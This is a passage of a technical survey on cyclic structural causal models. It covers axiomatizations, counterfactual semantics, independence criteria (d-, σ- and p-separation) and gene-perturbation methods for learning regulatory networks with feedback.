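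The completeness proof builds a model from any consistent set of statements. Each variable's equation comes from the statements about interventions on all the other variables. Halpern then checks that the model satisfies the statements about interventions on fewer variables. For models with unique solutions, he uses reversibility to show that the constructed equations have no second solution.

Halpern could not find a complete system for the unrestricted class in the simpler language, which has only statements of the form Y_x = y. He did not consider this a great loss, because that language suits models with unique solutions. He also suggested extending the logic to mechanisms that allow several values for a variable even when all the others are fixed, but did not work out the details.

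### Deciding whether a statement can be true

If the variables and their possible values are fixed and finite, there are finitely many models, and a computer can check a statement against each of them in time proportional to the statement's length, though the number of models may be enormous. If the variables and values are part of the problem, deciding whether any acyclic model satisfies a statement is NP-complete. This is as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true, for which nobody knows a fast general method. For the two wider classes, Halpern proved that the problem is at least this hard. He believed that it is no harder but couldn't prove it.

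In the first two classes, one can ignore any variable that a statement doesn't mention, but this fails in the unrestricted class. Consider the statement that after do(X = 0), some solution has Y = 0 and some solution has Y = 1. No model with only X and Y satisfies it, because the mechanism of Y returns one value when X is 0. Add a third variable Z, let all three take the values 0 and 1, and make each equal to the sum of the other two, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Setting X to 0 then leaves Y = Z and Z = Y, which has one solution with Y = 0 and another with Y = 1. Hiding Z, as Bongers and colleagues do, would give Y an arrow to itself, and Halpern's definition doesn't allow a mechanism to depend on its own variable. Halpern shows that a single extra variable with enough values can replace all the unmentioned variables of a large model.

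### Models that list outcomes directly

An SCM maps a context and an intervention to a set of outcomes, which are the solutions of its equations. The generalised structural-equations models (GSEMs) of Peters and Halpern drop the equations and specify the outcomes directly. The only requirement is effectiveness, which means that every outcome of do(X = x) must have X = x. A modeller may also exclude interventions that are impossible or meaningless.

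A GSEM of a continuous-time process can list the paths that solve the process's differential equations. GSEMs are as expressive as the causal constraints models in the tank section, but their definition is simpler. GSEMs have no equations from which to draw the usual causal graph, so the do-calculus and other graphical tools don't apply.

With its original faucet and drain, the tank settles at a depth of 3 and an outflow of 6. If a pump instead holds the outflow at 6, the depth stays at its starting value, say 5. Composition fails here, because forcing the outflow to take its resting value changes the resting depth. Since composition holds in every SCM, no SCM for depth, pressure and outflow can give exactly these outcomes, even if the starting depth is an exogenous variable. Galles and Pearl's remedy of adding the previous state therefore doesn't always work within structural equations.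 A GSEM can represent both outcomes.

Peters and Halpern use a shell game as an example. One of two shells hides a dollar. When Suzy turns over a shell, the house turns over the other, and she wins the dollar if it was under the shell she picked. Both shells end up turned over whichever she picks, but her winnings differ, so no equation can give her winnings from the final state of the shells. A GSEM with two allowed interventions, one for each shell, represents the game. An acyclic SCM could also represent it if the modeller added Suzy's choice as a variable and intervened on that, so the example depends on which variables the modeller includes.

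Halpern and Peters (2022), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, axiomatize GSEMs. For finite GSEMs, effectiveness, the two axioms in the table about a variable's value, propositional logic and the two principles for "all" are enough. Each remaining property of interest needs one more axiom. Composition enforces what they call coherence, which means that an outcome in which Y = y must remain an outcome after do(Y = y). Separate axioms require at least one outcome and at most one. Reversibility has no useful counterpart when there are infinitely many variables, because it has to mention all of them.

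Halpern's axiom is too weak to guarantee acyclicity when an intervention can have several outcomes. Suppose that A, B and C are each 0 or 1, that any one of them can be set, and that the outcomes are all the combinations whose sum is even. Setting one variable still allows each of the others to be 0 or 1, so no variable seems to affect any other. But A and B are equal if C is set to 0 and different if C is set to 1. In any ordering of the variables, setting the last one changes the possible combinations of the earlier two. Halpern and Peters classify the model as cyclic, so their axiom considers the joint values of several variables.

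With infinitely many variables, the language can't distinguish all models, because each statement mentions only finitely many variables. For example, if each variable is 0 or 1, one model could allow exactly the outcomes with finitely many 0s, and another exactly those with finitely many 1s. The two models have no outcome in common but satisfy the same statements.

### Lewis's nearest worlds

Philosophers had a logic of counterfactuals before Pearl developed his. In David Lewis's account, which builds on similar work by Robert Stalnaker, "if A were the case, B would be" is true if B holds in all the possible worlds nearest to ours where A holds. Galles and Pearl later compared Lewis's approach with Pearl's and proposed a measure of distance based on interventions. According to *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025), one world is nearer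 to another on this measure if fewer local interventions are needed to transform the first into the second.

Reversibility isn't part of Lewis's logic. Suppose that neither Ann nor Bob went to a party, but that each would have gone if the other had. Lewis's account allows this, since in the nearest world where either goes, both go. In a model with unique solutions, reversibility implies that both went. The unrestricted class of models can represent the story with the equations A = B and B = A, which have one solution in which both go and another in which neither does.

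Galles and Pearl concluded that for acyclic models, the causal framework adds no restrictions to Lewis's. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, objects that their argument supports the opposite conclusion, because it shows that acyclic models satisfy all of Lewis's axioms that they considered, and reversibility as well. He corrects their result by proving that if we also restrict Lewis's structures to a class he defines as acyclic, the same statements are valid in both frameworks, as long as no "if" clause contains "or".

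The agreement ends with loops, even when every intervention has one outcome. Here is a loop of this kind, with values 0 and 1:

- B = 1 if A = 1 and C = 0, and B = 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B = 1 and A = 0, and C = 0 otherwise
- A = 1 if C = 1 and B = 0, and A = 0 otherwise

Setting A to 1 gives B = 1 and C = 0. Setting B to 1 gives C = 1 and A = 0. Setting C to 1 gives A = 1 and B = 0. No measure of distance between worlds can reproduce these results. The nearest world with A = 1 also has B = 1, so the nearest world with B = 1 is at least as close. By the same reasoning, the nearest world with C = 1 is at least as close as the nearest with B = 1, and the nearest with A = 1 is at least as close as the nearest with C = 1, so all three distances are equal. The nearest world with A = 1 is then also one of the nearest with B = 1. Every such world must have C = 1, but this one has C = 0.

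This argument compares worlds in which A = 1 or B = 1. Galles and Pearl had set aside Lewis's axiom about "or" in the "if" clause because their language couldn't express such clauses. Halpern shows that one may need the axiom to prove statements that don't contain "or". Since models with unique solutions also satisfy reversibility, neither framework includes the other. Interventions also have no obvious counterpart to an "or" clause. In Halpern's example, a candidate would have won if he had picked another running mate or spent his money more wisely, and it is unclear which equation to replace.

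*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* reports that Jiji Zhang identified a subclass of causal models, the solution-conservative models, in which the principles corresponding to Lewis's axioms all hold. The paper itself instead represents causal knowledge as a set of rules. Without using interventions, it interprets the "small miracle" that Lewis needs to make the antecedent A true as the smallest change to those rules.

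## Reading independence from a graph with loops

Halpern's logic starts from the equations, or from known results of interventions. Researchers often have only data and a proposed causal graph. They can still test the graph, because its arrows imply that certain variables are independent. For acyclic graphs, d-separation is the rule that finds these independences. In graphs with loops, d-separation sometimes gives wrong answers, and the right replacement depends on the kind of model.

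### d-separation on an acyclic graph

Suppose rain R and a leaking pipe L both wet a field, and the moisture M affects the crop's growth C. The arrows are R → M, L → M and M → C. Rain and leaks are independent, but they become dependent once we know the moisture. If the soil is wet and it hasn't rained, the pipe is probably leaking. Growth and rain are dependent, but once we know the moisture, the rain gives no further information about growth.

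A path between two variables is a chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if both of its arrows on that path point into it, like M on the path R → M ← L. To condition on a set of variables is to consider only cases where they have given values. The set blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a non-collider that is in the set
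- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set

Two variables are d-separated given a set of variables if the set blocks every path between them. For acyclic SCMs, d-separation is sound, meaning that d-separated variables are independent given the set. It is also complete, meaning that if two variables are not d-separated given the set, some model with the same graph makes them dependent given the set. In the field example, conditioning on M blocks the path from R to C. Conditioning on M opens the path from R to L, and so does conditioning on C, because growth is a clue to moisture.

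### A loop for which d-separation fails

The section on simple models mentioned a model that violates d-separation, with four independent, normally distributed disturbances:

- F = E1
- G = E2
- H = F·J + E3
- J = G·H + E4

Two paths connect F and G, namely F → H → J ← G and F → H ← J ← G. Without conditioning, a collider blocks each path, so F and G are d-separated. If we condition on H and J, the non-collider H blocks the first path and the non-collider J blocks the second, so F and G are again d-separated. F and G are independent without conditioning, but they are dependent given H and J. Peter Spirtes published this example in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* (1995).

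To see the dependence, we need the joint density of the four variables. The equations give each disturbance in terms of the variables: E1 = F, E2 = G, E3 = H − F·J and E4 = J − G·H. The density of the variables at a point is the density of the corresponding disturbances, multiplied by the factor by which this map stretches volumes. That factor is the absolute value of the determinant of the map's derivatives. It comes only from the block for H and J, which has rows (1, −F) and (−G, 1) and determinant 1 − F·G. With φ for the standard normal density,

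p(f, g, h, j) = φ(f) · φ(g) · φ(h − fj) · φ(j − gh) · |1 − fg|.

Now fix h and j. The terms φ(f) and φ(h − fj) depend only on f, and the terms φ(g) and φ(j − gh) depend only on g. If there were no other terms, F and G would be independent given H and J. But |1 − fg| is not a function of f times a function of g. For example, if H and J are both 0 and F is 1, the density of G is zero at 1 and positive at −1. If F is −1, it is the other way round. (Spirtes prints the reciprocal of this factor. This appears to be a slip, but his conclusion stands, because the reciprocal doesn't split either.)

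The product F·G is the gain around the loop. When it is close to 1, the loop amplifies the disturbances, and H and J spread over a wide range. Finding both near 0 is therefore evidence that the gain is not close to 1, and so evidence about F and G jointly.

The failure occurs even when the gain never equals 1. If F and G are spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9, the model is simple, but the factor |1 − fg| remains. Given H = J = 0 and F = 0.9, a value of G near −0.9 is more than nine times as likely as one near 0.9.

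In a linear model, the factor is constant. With H = aF + bJ + E3 and J = cG + dH + E4, it is |1 − bd|, so the density splits, which makes F and G independent given H and J. Spirtes proved that d-separation is sound and complete for linear models with independent disturbances, with or without loops. He extended the result to correlations in models with dependent disturbances by adding a hidden common cause for each dependent pair.

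In an acyclic model, each variable is independent of everything not downstream of it, given its parents. Models with loops lack this property, even when they are linear. For example, the parents of J are G and H, and F is not downstream of J, but F and J are dependent given G and H. If H is high and F is low, J is a likely reason, because J affects H.

### Discrete variables and Neal's counterexample

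For discrete variables, the change of variables involves no volume factor. Suppose that F, G, H and J have finitely many values and that the equations have exactly one solution. The variables take the values f, g, h and j exactly when each disturbance satisfies its own equation at those values. Since the disturbances are independent, the probability of these values is a product of four terms, one for each equation. For fixed h and j, this product splits into a part that depends on f and a part that depends on g.

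Pearl and Dechter (1996), in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, claimed that d-separation is sound for every model with independent disturbances, finitely many values and exactly one solution. Radford Neal refuted the claim in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (2000). His example has seven variables, but he notes that one of them is dispensable. Without it, the model has six variables, each 0 or 1:

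- A and B are independent fair coin tosses
- P = Q and Q = P
- S = 1 if A + B + P is odd and T = 0, and S = 0 otherwise
- T = 1 if A + B + P is odd and S = 1, and T = 0 otherwise

If A + B + P is odd, T must equal S and S must differ from T, which is impossible. So the sum is even, and S and T are 0. P and Q are then 0 if the tosses agree and 1 if they differ, so there is exactly one solution for each result of the tosses. Given P, A determines B. But every path between A and B has a collider at S or T, and P is not downstream of either, so A and B are d-separated given P.

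Pearl and Dechter's proof discards the equations for every variable that isn't upstream of the ones in question, on the assumption that they can't restrict what happens upstream. Neal points out that in this model they do. The equations for P and Q alone have two solutions, and the equations for S and T rule out one of them. The model isn't simple, because setting S and T to 0 leaves P and Q with both solutions.

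Pearl suggested to Neal a repair that also requires repeated updating to reach the unique solution from any starting values. In such a process, influence travels only along the arrows, so variables downstream can't affect those upstream. Neal's example doesn't meet this requirement, because S and T flip back and forth forever from some starting values, whatever the order of updating.

Forré and Mooij (2017) proved a corrected theorem that doesn't involve updating in *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*. A set of variables is ancestral if it contains everything upstream of its members. If all the variables are discrete, and the equations of every ancestral set have exactly one solution for almost every value of the disturbances, then d-separation implies independence. Neal's example fails this condition because P and Q form an ancestral set whose equations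 have two solutions. Simple SCMs always meet the condition on solutions, so d-separation implies independence in simple SCMs with discrete variables.

We cannot always apply this theorem to a continuous model by rounding its values. Pearl and Dechter hoped that violations of d-separation would not be severe in continuous systems that a discrete model approximates well, though they warned that rounding can make a stable system unstable. Neal replied that the problem reappears as missing or multiple solutions in the discrete model. For example, the loop X = Y, Y = 0.9X + E has one solution for each E. If we round Y to the nearest whole number, every whole number from −4 to 4 is a solution when E = 0. If the coefficient is −0.9 instead, the rounded loop has no solution when E = 1.

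In a rounded version of the model of F, G, H and J, the average number of solutions for given values of F and G is about 1/|1 − FG|, no matter how fine the rounding is. The average is about 5.3 when both are 0.9, and about 0.55 when one is 0.9 and the other is −0.9. Rounding therefore replaces the stretching factor with a varying number of solutions, so the theorem for discrete variables doesn't apply.

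### σ-separation

σ-separation, Forré and Mooij's replacement for d-separation, uses the strongly connected components of the graph. In the example, H and J form one component, and F and G are each a component of their own. The rule for colliders is the same as in d-separation, but a non-collider in the conditioning set blocks a path only if the path leaves it along an arrow to a different component.

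On the path F → H → J ← G, the arrow out of H leads to J, which is in the same component as H, so conditioning on H doesn't block the path. J is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path. F and G are therefore not σ-separated given H and J, which agrees with the density. When we condition on nothing, the colliders block both paths as before, so F and G are σ-separated.

We now add a variable K = H + E5, which affects nothing in the loop. The path F → H → K leaves the component at H, so conditioning on H blocks it. F and K are therefore independent given H, just as rain and growth are independent given moisture.

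The criterion works because we can solve a loop as a unit. Solving the equations for H and J gives

H = (E3 + F·E4)/(1 − F·G) and J = (E4 + G·E3)/(1 − F·G).

H and J are now each a function of everything that enters the loop. These two formulas describe an acyclic model in which F, G and both disturbances have arrows to H and to J, and d-separation is sound for that model. Forré and Mooij prove that σ-separation on the original graph gives the same results as d-separation on this acyclic graph. In 1995, Spirtes introduced a similar construction called the collapsed graph and proved its soundness under stronger assumptions.

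Forré and Mooij's theorem requires each strongly connected component to have a function that gives the values of its variables from its disturbances and the variables with arrows into it. The function need not be the only solution of the equations. Simple SCMs meet this condition, and so do modular SCMs, which come with a chosen solution for every loop. The normal version of the model of F, G, H and J is not simple, but it meets the condition because F·G equals 1 with probability zero. Neal's example fails the condition because nothing enters the loop of P and Q, so the function would have to be a constant, but P varies with the coin tosses. A and B are σ-separated given P in that example, so σ-separation wrongly implies that they are independent given P, as d-separation does.

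A drawback of σ-separation is that it never separates two variables in the same component, whatever we condition on. Consider a ring of four variables, W → X → Y → Z → W. In a linear model, X and Z are independent given W and Y, and d-separation shows this but σ-separation does not. σ-separation is cautious here because the independence can fail in a nonlinear ring. Forré and Mooij's example is

- W = Z + E1
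- X = W·E2
- Y = X + E3
- Z = Y·E4

Its density contains the factor |wy − xz|, which ties X to Z when W and Y are fixed.

### Intervening and learning graphs with σ-separation

The three rules of Pearl's do-calculus let us drop an observation, replace an action with the matching observation, or drop an action. Each rule applies when a particular separation holds in a graph. To state the conditions for a variable V, we can add a switch to the graph. The switch is an extra variable with an arrow into V, and it either leaves the mechanism of V alone or sets V to a constant. If Y is separated from the switch given V, then observing V = v and setting V = v give the same distribution for Y. If Y is separated from the switch without conditioning on V, then acting on V doesn't affect Y. For simple SCMs, the rules remain valid if we use σ-separation.

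In the example, suppose we know H and J and want to estimate G. The estimate depends on whether someone set H or we only observed it. σ-separation allows for this because, given H and J, it leaves the path switch → H → J ← G open. d-separation blocks that path and the only other one, switch → H ← J ← G, so it wrongly implies that the difference doesn't matter. To see the difference, take the version of the model in which F and G are spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9. If someone set H to h, the density of G given J = j is proportional to φ(j − gh) over that range. If we only observed H, we also have to average the factor 1 − fg over the likely values of F. For h = j = 1, this multiplies the density by roughly 1 − 0.23g, so high values of G are less likely than they would be if someone had set H.

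Algorithms such as Fast Causal Inference learn graphs by testing data for independence. They usually assume that the data contain no independences beyond those that the graph implies. Suppose F and G are independent in the data, but each is dependent on H. Then H can't be a cause of F, because the open path between G and H would continue along the arrows from H to F and make F and G dependent. This argument involves no conditioning, so it is valid with or without loops.

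If we can assume only σ-separation, independence tests cannot establish that a loop exists, because some acyclic graph always implies the same independences. In our example, one such graph has arrows from F and G to both H and J, and an arrow from H to J. The tests can tell us more in linear models, where d-separation holds. Spirtes notes that no acyclic graph, even with extra variables, implies exactly the independences that d-separation gives for this loop, so finding F and G independent both with and without conditioning on H and J is evidence of a loop. But we could not tell from the data whether F acts on H or J because, as Thomas Richardson pointed out, a graph with the same loop and arrows F → J and G → H implies the same independences.

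### A probability rule for several solutions

The criteria so far don't cover models that have two solutions for some values of the disturbances and none for others. Carla Ferradini, Victor Gitton and V. Vilasini address these in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*. They assume that every variable has finitely many values, and they turn the cyclic model into an acyclic one in four steps:

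1. Choose some variables whose outgoing arrows, once removed, leave no loops.
2. For each chosen variable, draw a guess at random from its possible values, and feed the guess to the variables that it used to affect.
3. Compute all the variables in order, and test whether each guess equals the value that its variable turns out to have.
4. Keep only the runs in which every guess is right.

Keeping only the runs with a certain result is called post-selection. The method is modeled on a version of quantum teleportation, in which post-selection makes one system act as a copy of another. Ferradini and colleagues prove that the resulting probabilities don't depend on which variables are cut. They also derive a formula that doesn't involve guesses, in which the probability of an assignment is the probability that the disturbances make it a solution, divided by the average number of solutions. For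 X = Y and Y = X with values 0 and 1, each of the two solutions gets probability 1/2.

The rule has stranger consequences when the number of solutions varies. Let F, G, H and J each be 0 or 1, where F and G are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.8. Let H be 1 if F and J differ and 0 otherwise, and let J be 1 if G and H differ and 0 otherwise. There are two solutions if F = G and none if F ≠ G. The probability that F = G = 1 is 0.64, and the probability that F = G = 0 is 0.04. Discarding the cases with no solution raises the probability that F = G = 1 to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94.

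So F and G are always equal, although nothing affects either of them and their disturbances are independent. This model has no solution under the definition Bongers and colleagues use, because the disturbances must keep their stated distribution and 32% of the time no values satisfy the equations. The rule of Ferradini and colleagues gives an answer by changing the distribution of the disturbances.

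The rule also lets effects influence their causes. Under do(H = 0), J equals G, there is always one solution, and F is 1 with probability 0.8. Setting H to 0 therefore lowers the probability that F = 1 from 0.94 to 0.8, although no arrows lead from H to F. This is hard to accept for a market or a water tank, where the disturbances occur whether or not the system can come to rest. Some accounts of time travel, discussed in a later section, allow such effects.

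When the average number of solutions is 1, the division has no effect, so the probability of an assignment is the product of each variable's probability given its parents, as in an acyclic model. Ferradini and colleagues prove that this holds only when the average is 1.

### p-separation and how the criteria compare

Ferradini and colleagues define p-separation (p for post-selection) on the acyclic graphs that their method produces. Two sets of variables are p-separated given a third if at least one way of cutting the loops leaves them d-separated given the third set and all the tests.

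In the example, every cut must include H or J. If we cut H, the graph has the path F → H ← J ← G, and the test is downstream of the collider H. Conditioning on the test opens the path, and cutting J instead has the same effect, so F and G are not p-separated when we condition on nothing else. If we also condition on H and J, the two non-colliders block every path between F and G, so they are p-separated.

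One successful cut is enough because a cut can add connections that have no effect on the probabilities. In the acyclic field example, we could cut the moisture M, which would connect rain and leaks through the test. They are still independent, as the uncut graph shows.

p-separation is sound and complete for all models with finitely many values, except those with no solution for any disturbances that can occur. According to *Cyclic quantum causal modelling with a graph separation theorem* (2025), the companion paper on quantum systems, completeness means that no sound criterion for the whole class can find more separations. In a narrower class, another criterion can. For simple SCMs with discrete variables, d-separation is sound and correctly shows that F and G are independent, which p-separation does not.

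The table lists which pairs each criterion separates.

| | d-separation | σ-separation | p-separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G, nothing conditioned on | separated | separated | not separated |
| F and G, given H and J | separated | not separated | separated |
| X and Z in the ring, given W and Y | separated | not separated | separated |
| A and B in Neal's example, given P | separated (wrongly) | separated (wrongly) | not separated |
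| Sound for | acyclic models, linear models, and discrete models in which every ancestral set has one solution | models in which a function gives each component's values from what enters it | models with finitely many values and some solution |

σ-separation and p-separation give opposite results for F and G because the two theorems treat the disturbances differently. In the continuous model, F and G keep their stated distributions, and |1 − fg| ties them together given H and J. If we round the values and apply the rule of Ferradini and colleagues, each pair of values for F and G gets extra weight in proportion to its average number of solutions, which is about 1/|1 − fg|. This cancels the factor that tied F to G given H and J, so they become independent there. But the extra weight also makes F and G dependent when nothing else is known.

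Ferradini and colleagues conclude that, for the ring of four, no model with finitely many values can make X and Z dependent given W and Y under their rule, whereas Forré and Mooij's continuous model does. Ferradini and colleagues have not extended p-separation to continuous variables, where a random guess has zero probability of being exactly right.

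## Gene-perturbation experiments on networks with feedback

If only σ-separation holds, independence tests cannot establish that a loop exists. Biologists can get stronger evidence by disabling genes and measuring how the others respond. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable a different gene in each group of cells, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Genes often regulate each other, so several research groups have fitted cyclic models to such data.

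### How a knock-out enters the model

*NODAGS-Flow* (Sethuraman, Lopez and colleagues, 2023), a method for learning nonlinear cyclic networks, treats a knock-out as a perfect intervention. Each gene's level follows the equation x_i = f_i(the other genes) + ε_i, where ε_i is a disturbance, and a knock-out replaces this equation with a constant level.

Salehkaleybar (2026), in *One Intervention per Component is Enough*, removes the influence of all other genes on the target but keeps the target's own production and decay. The two versions can disagree about the direction of an effect. Suppose that gene X activates gene Y, and Y suppresses X:

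- X = 2 − Y/2
- Y = X

Both genes have an equilibrium level of 4/3. Under do(X = 0), Y falls to 0. Salehkaleybar's intervention removes the suppression of X, so X and Y both rise to 2, although a biologist would hardly expect disabling a gene to increase its activity.

*SCOUT* uses soft interventions and also has to infer which gene each experiment altered. A treatment can also change a regulator's activity without changing its abundance, so that the affected equations are those of the molecules it regulates. Mooij (2013) introduced such activity interventions for biochemical reactions in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*.

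### What the model assumes about cells

Sequencing destroys the cell, so each cell provides only one snapshot (*Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics*, 2023). To interpret a snapshot, *SCOUT* assumes that each cell repeatedly updates its gene expression by x(next) = f(x) + ε, with ε constant, and that the researcher measures the cell after its expression has settled. Each value of ε must lead to a single resting state, before and after every intervention. Like *NODAGS-Flow*, *SCOUT* ensures this by making the mechanisms contractive.

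Salehkaleybar instead models gene levels as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each gene's level changes at a rate that is linear in the levels of all the genes, plus noise. Because the noise continues, the levels in a single cell never settle, but their distribution across many cells stays constant. If the process is stable, there is exactly one such distribution after each intervention.

Both assumptions rule out a pair of genes that suppress each other and can settle with either one active. *Interpretable Neural ODEs for Gene Regulatory Network Discovery under Perturbations* (2025), which proposes a rival method, makes the related objection that linear processes predict only normal distributions and so struggle to model perturbations that send cells to different fates.

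### The pair condition

Take the same two genes, measure each as a deviation from its average, and add independent, normally distributed disturbances with variance 1:

- X = −Y/2 + E1
- Y = X + E2

In unperturbed cells, X has variance 5/9, Y has variance 8/9 and their covariance is 2/9. An acyclic model in which Y = 0.4X plus an independent disturbance produces the same data if we choose the variances to match. The models differ when an experimenter raises X by one unit, which raises Y by 1 in the loop and by 0.4 in the acyclic model.

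That experiment measures the effect of X on Y but not the effect of Y on X, because setting X removes the equation for X. Measuring the effect of Y on X requires a second experiment that sets Y and leaves X free. In that experiment, X falls by half a unit. Hidden common causes do not bias these measurements, because setting a gene removes their influence on it.

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012) extended this reasoning to any number of variables. Their pair condition requires, for every two genes X and Y, one experiment that sets X and leaves Y free and another that does the reverse. If an experiment raises gene i by one unit and leaves gene u free, the change in u equals the direct effect of i on u plus the sum, over the other free genes, of each gene's direct effect on u times its measured change. This gives one linear equation for the direct effects on u, and the pair condition ensures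 that there are as many equations as unknowns. *Equilibrium Causal Games* describes the condition as a complete characterisation of when perfect interventions identify a linear cyclic model with hidden causes.

For 61 genes, the condition requires 61 experiments if each one sets a single gene. If biologists could set about 30 genes at once, eight experiments would be enough. There are 70 ways to choose four experiments out of eight, so each gene can be set in a different combination of four. Then, for any ordered pair of genes, at least one experiment sets the first but not the second.

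We need fewer interventions if there are no hidden causes. Suppose we set only X and find that its effect on Y is 1. In unperturbed cells, Y − X is then E2, which must be independent of E1 = X − aY, where a is the unknown effect of Y on X. Y − X has covariance −1/3 with X and 2/3 with Y, so a = −1/2. Salehkaleybar proves a similar result for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. One intervention in each strongly connected component identifies all the parameters up to a common scale if the noise of different genes is independent, a single component lies upstream of all the others, and some technical conditions hold. Salehkaleybar checks these technical conditions numerically but does not prove that they usually hold.

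### backShift and shifts of unknown size

Many treatments raise or lower a gene's level by an unmeasured amount that varies between cells, rather than setting it to a fixed value. Rothenhäusler, Heinze, Peters and Meinshausen (2015) designed backShift for linear cyclic models with such shifts. The method can be used without knowing which genes a treatment shifted, and it allows hidden common causes.

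To see how it works, let a be the effect of Y on X and b the effect of X on Y. If the shifts are independent of each other and of the disturbances, subtracting the variances and covariance of unperturbed cells from those of treated cells removes the contribution of the disturbances. The differences must satisfy

(1 + ab) · Δcov(X, Y) = b · Δvar(X) + a · Δvar(Y).

Suppose one treatment adds a shift with variance 2.25 to X. In our loop, both variances and the covariance then rise by 1, so 1 + ab = a + b, and therefore a = 1 or b = 1. A second treatment adds a shift with the same variance to Y. The variance of X then rises by 0.25, the variance of Y rises by 1 and the covariance falls by 0.5, so a = −1/2 or b = −2. Two loops fit both treatments, the correct one with a = −1/2 and b = 1, and a wrong one with a = 1 and b = −2. In the wrong loop, the first treatment shifts Y and the second shifts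 X.

backShift chooses between them by assuming that the gain of every loop is less than 1 in size. The correct loop has gain −1/2 and the wrong one −2, so the assumption that cells settle does part of the identifying. The method also needs measurements of the variables themselves. *Equilibrium Causal Games* proves that if researchers see only unknown mixtures of the variables, shifts alone no longer identify the loop.

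### Bicycle, NODAGS-Flow and SCOUT

Bicycle (Rohbeck et al., 2024) uses an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and calculates the covariance of the genes after each intervention. Salehkaleybar says it recovers networks and predicts new interventions well on single-cell data, but notes that its theory guarantees identification only if researchers intervene on all but one gene. *Interpretable Neural ODEs for Gene Regulatory Network Discovery under Perturbations* states that it can handle only about a hundred genes.

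*NODAGS-Flow* models the mechanisms with neural networks and chooses the causal network that makes the data most probable, with a penalty on the number of arrows. Sethuraman and colleagues compared it with LLC, the linear cyclic algorithm of Hyttinen and colleagues, and with three acyclic methods: NOTEARS and GOLEM, which are linear, and DCDI, which is nonlinear. The methods trained on single-variable interventions in simulated networks of 20 variables, then predicted the results of interventions on two or three variables. *NODAGS-Flow* matched LLC on linear data and did best on nonlinear networks with loops. When the true network was acyclic and nonlinear, it performed about as well as DCDI. Given only observational data, it did worse than the acyclic methods because its search was not limited to networks without loops.

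*SCOUT* extends this approach to non-normal disturbances and to soft interventions with unknown targets. Its main simulations use 10 variables, with one experiment per variable and 1,000 samples per experiment. The score for finding the targets is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With normal disturbances and shifts, *SCOUT* scored 1.00 on networks of 10 to 70 variables, while backShift fell from 0.90 to 0.03. When the intervention instead reversed the sign of a mechanism, *SCOUT* scored only 0.26 and backShift did equally badly.

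These simulations use contractive mechanisms, as *SCOUT* assumes. SERGIO, a simulator of gene regulation in single cells, does not guarantee contraction, so it is a harder test. On 10 simulated genes with one knock-out each, *SCOUT* found the targets with a score of 0.98, against 0.43 for backShift. It also recovered the network better than the other methods, though not perfectly.

### Scoring a network that nobody knows

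The true network in real cells isn't known, so researchers test a model's predictions on data held back from training. *NODAGS-Flow*, *SCOUT* and Salehkaleybar all use a screen of 218,331 melanoma cells that Frangieh and colleagues published in 2021. The cells grew alone, with immune cells, or with the signalling protein interferon-γ. All three studies analyse only the same 61 of about 20,000 genes.

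Sethuraman and colleagues held back 10% of the knock-outs, about six genes, and repeated this with five different splits. They scored each method by the likelihood it gave to the held-out cells and by its mean absolute error. *NODAGS-Flow* beat every baseline on both scores in all three conditions, though the results appear in plots without a table of numbers. LLC, the other cyclic method, did worse than all the acyclic ones. Sethuraman and colleagues attribute this to its linearity and its assumption that knocked-out genes have mean 0 and variance 1, which is false for these cells. The ranking therefore depends on more than whether a method allows loops.

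The mean absolute error also favours cyclic models by construction. To compute it, one predicts each gene's level in a held-out cell from the measured levels of the other genes, then averages the absolute errors. An acyclic model can predict a gene only from genes upstream of it, while a cyclic model can also use the genes it affects. Suppose that X = E1 and Y = X + E2, with normal disturbances of variance 1. The correct model has an average error of 0.80. Adding a false arrow from Y to X, so that the model predicts X as Y/2, reduces the error to 0.68. The likelihood penalises the false arrow because it includes the determinant that appeared in the density of F, G, H and J.

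*SCOUT* reports a better likelihood than its competitors on the same cells in all three conditions, and attributes this to its flexible treatment of the disturbances. It claims only to be competitive on mean absolute error. The competitors it names for this test are all cyclic, and it compares itself with acyclic methods only on simulated networks without loops. It says it predicts unseen interventions, but the 90–10 data split it describes could leave cells from every knock-out in both parts. *SCOUT* learns an experiment's target from that experiment's own cells, so it is unclear how it would score a knock-out absent from its training data.

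Salehkaleybar rejects the mean absolute error of predicted averages for these data because predicting that a knock-out changes nothing scores almost as well as a prediction based on the average of the held-out cells. Salehkaleybar instead uses two scores, both better when higher, which the table lists in the following order. The differential expression score measures how well the predicted and observed results agree on which genes change. The perturbation score measures whether a prediction resembles the effect of the right knock-out more than the effects of others.

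| Prediction | With immune cells | Alone | With interferon-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.33, 0.57 | 0.33, 0.57 | 0.35, 0.67 |
| model fitted to covariances only, similar to Bicycle | 0.51, 0.43 | 0.46, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.43 |
| model fitted to averages and covariances | 0.43, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.63 | 0.47, 0.70 |
| average of the held-out cells | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.42, 0.67 | 0.36, 0.70 |

The full model equals or beats the forecast of no change on every score, but its advantage on the perturbation score is only 0.03 to 0.10. With about six held-out knock-outs, that is less than one place in a ranking. The comparison contains no acyclic model, so the evidence that cyclic models predict unseen knock-outs better than acyclic ones comes mainly from the success of *NODAGS-Flow* on one screen. LLC failed on the same cells, which counts against claiming this advantage for cyclic models in general.

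### Why a better prediction does not establish a loop

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* notes that an association may come from a direct effect, a hidden common cause or feedback at equilibrium, and that more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Gene knock-outs can distinguish them, but a model that ignores hidden causes may still infer a feedback loop that doesn't exist and predict better because of it.

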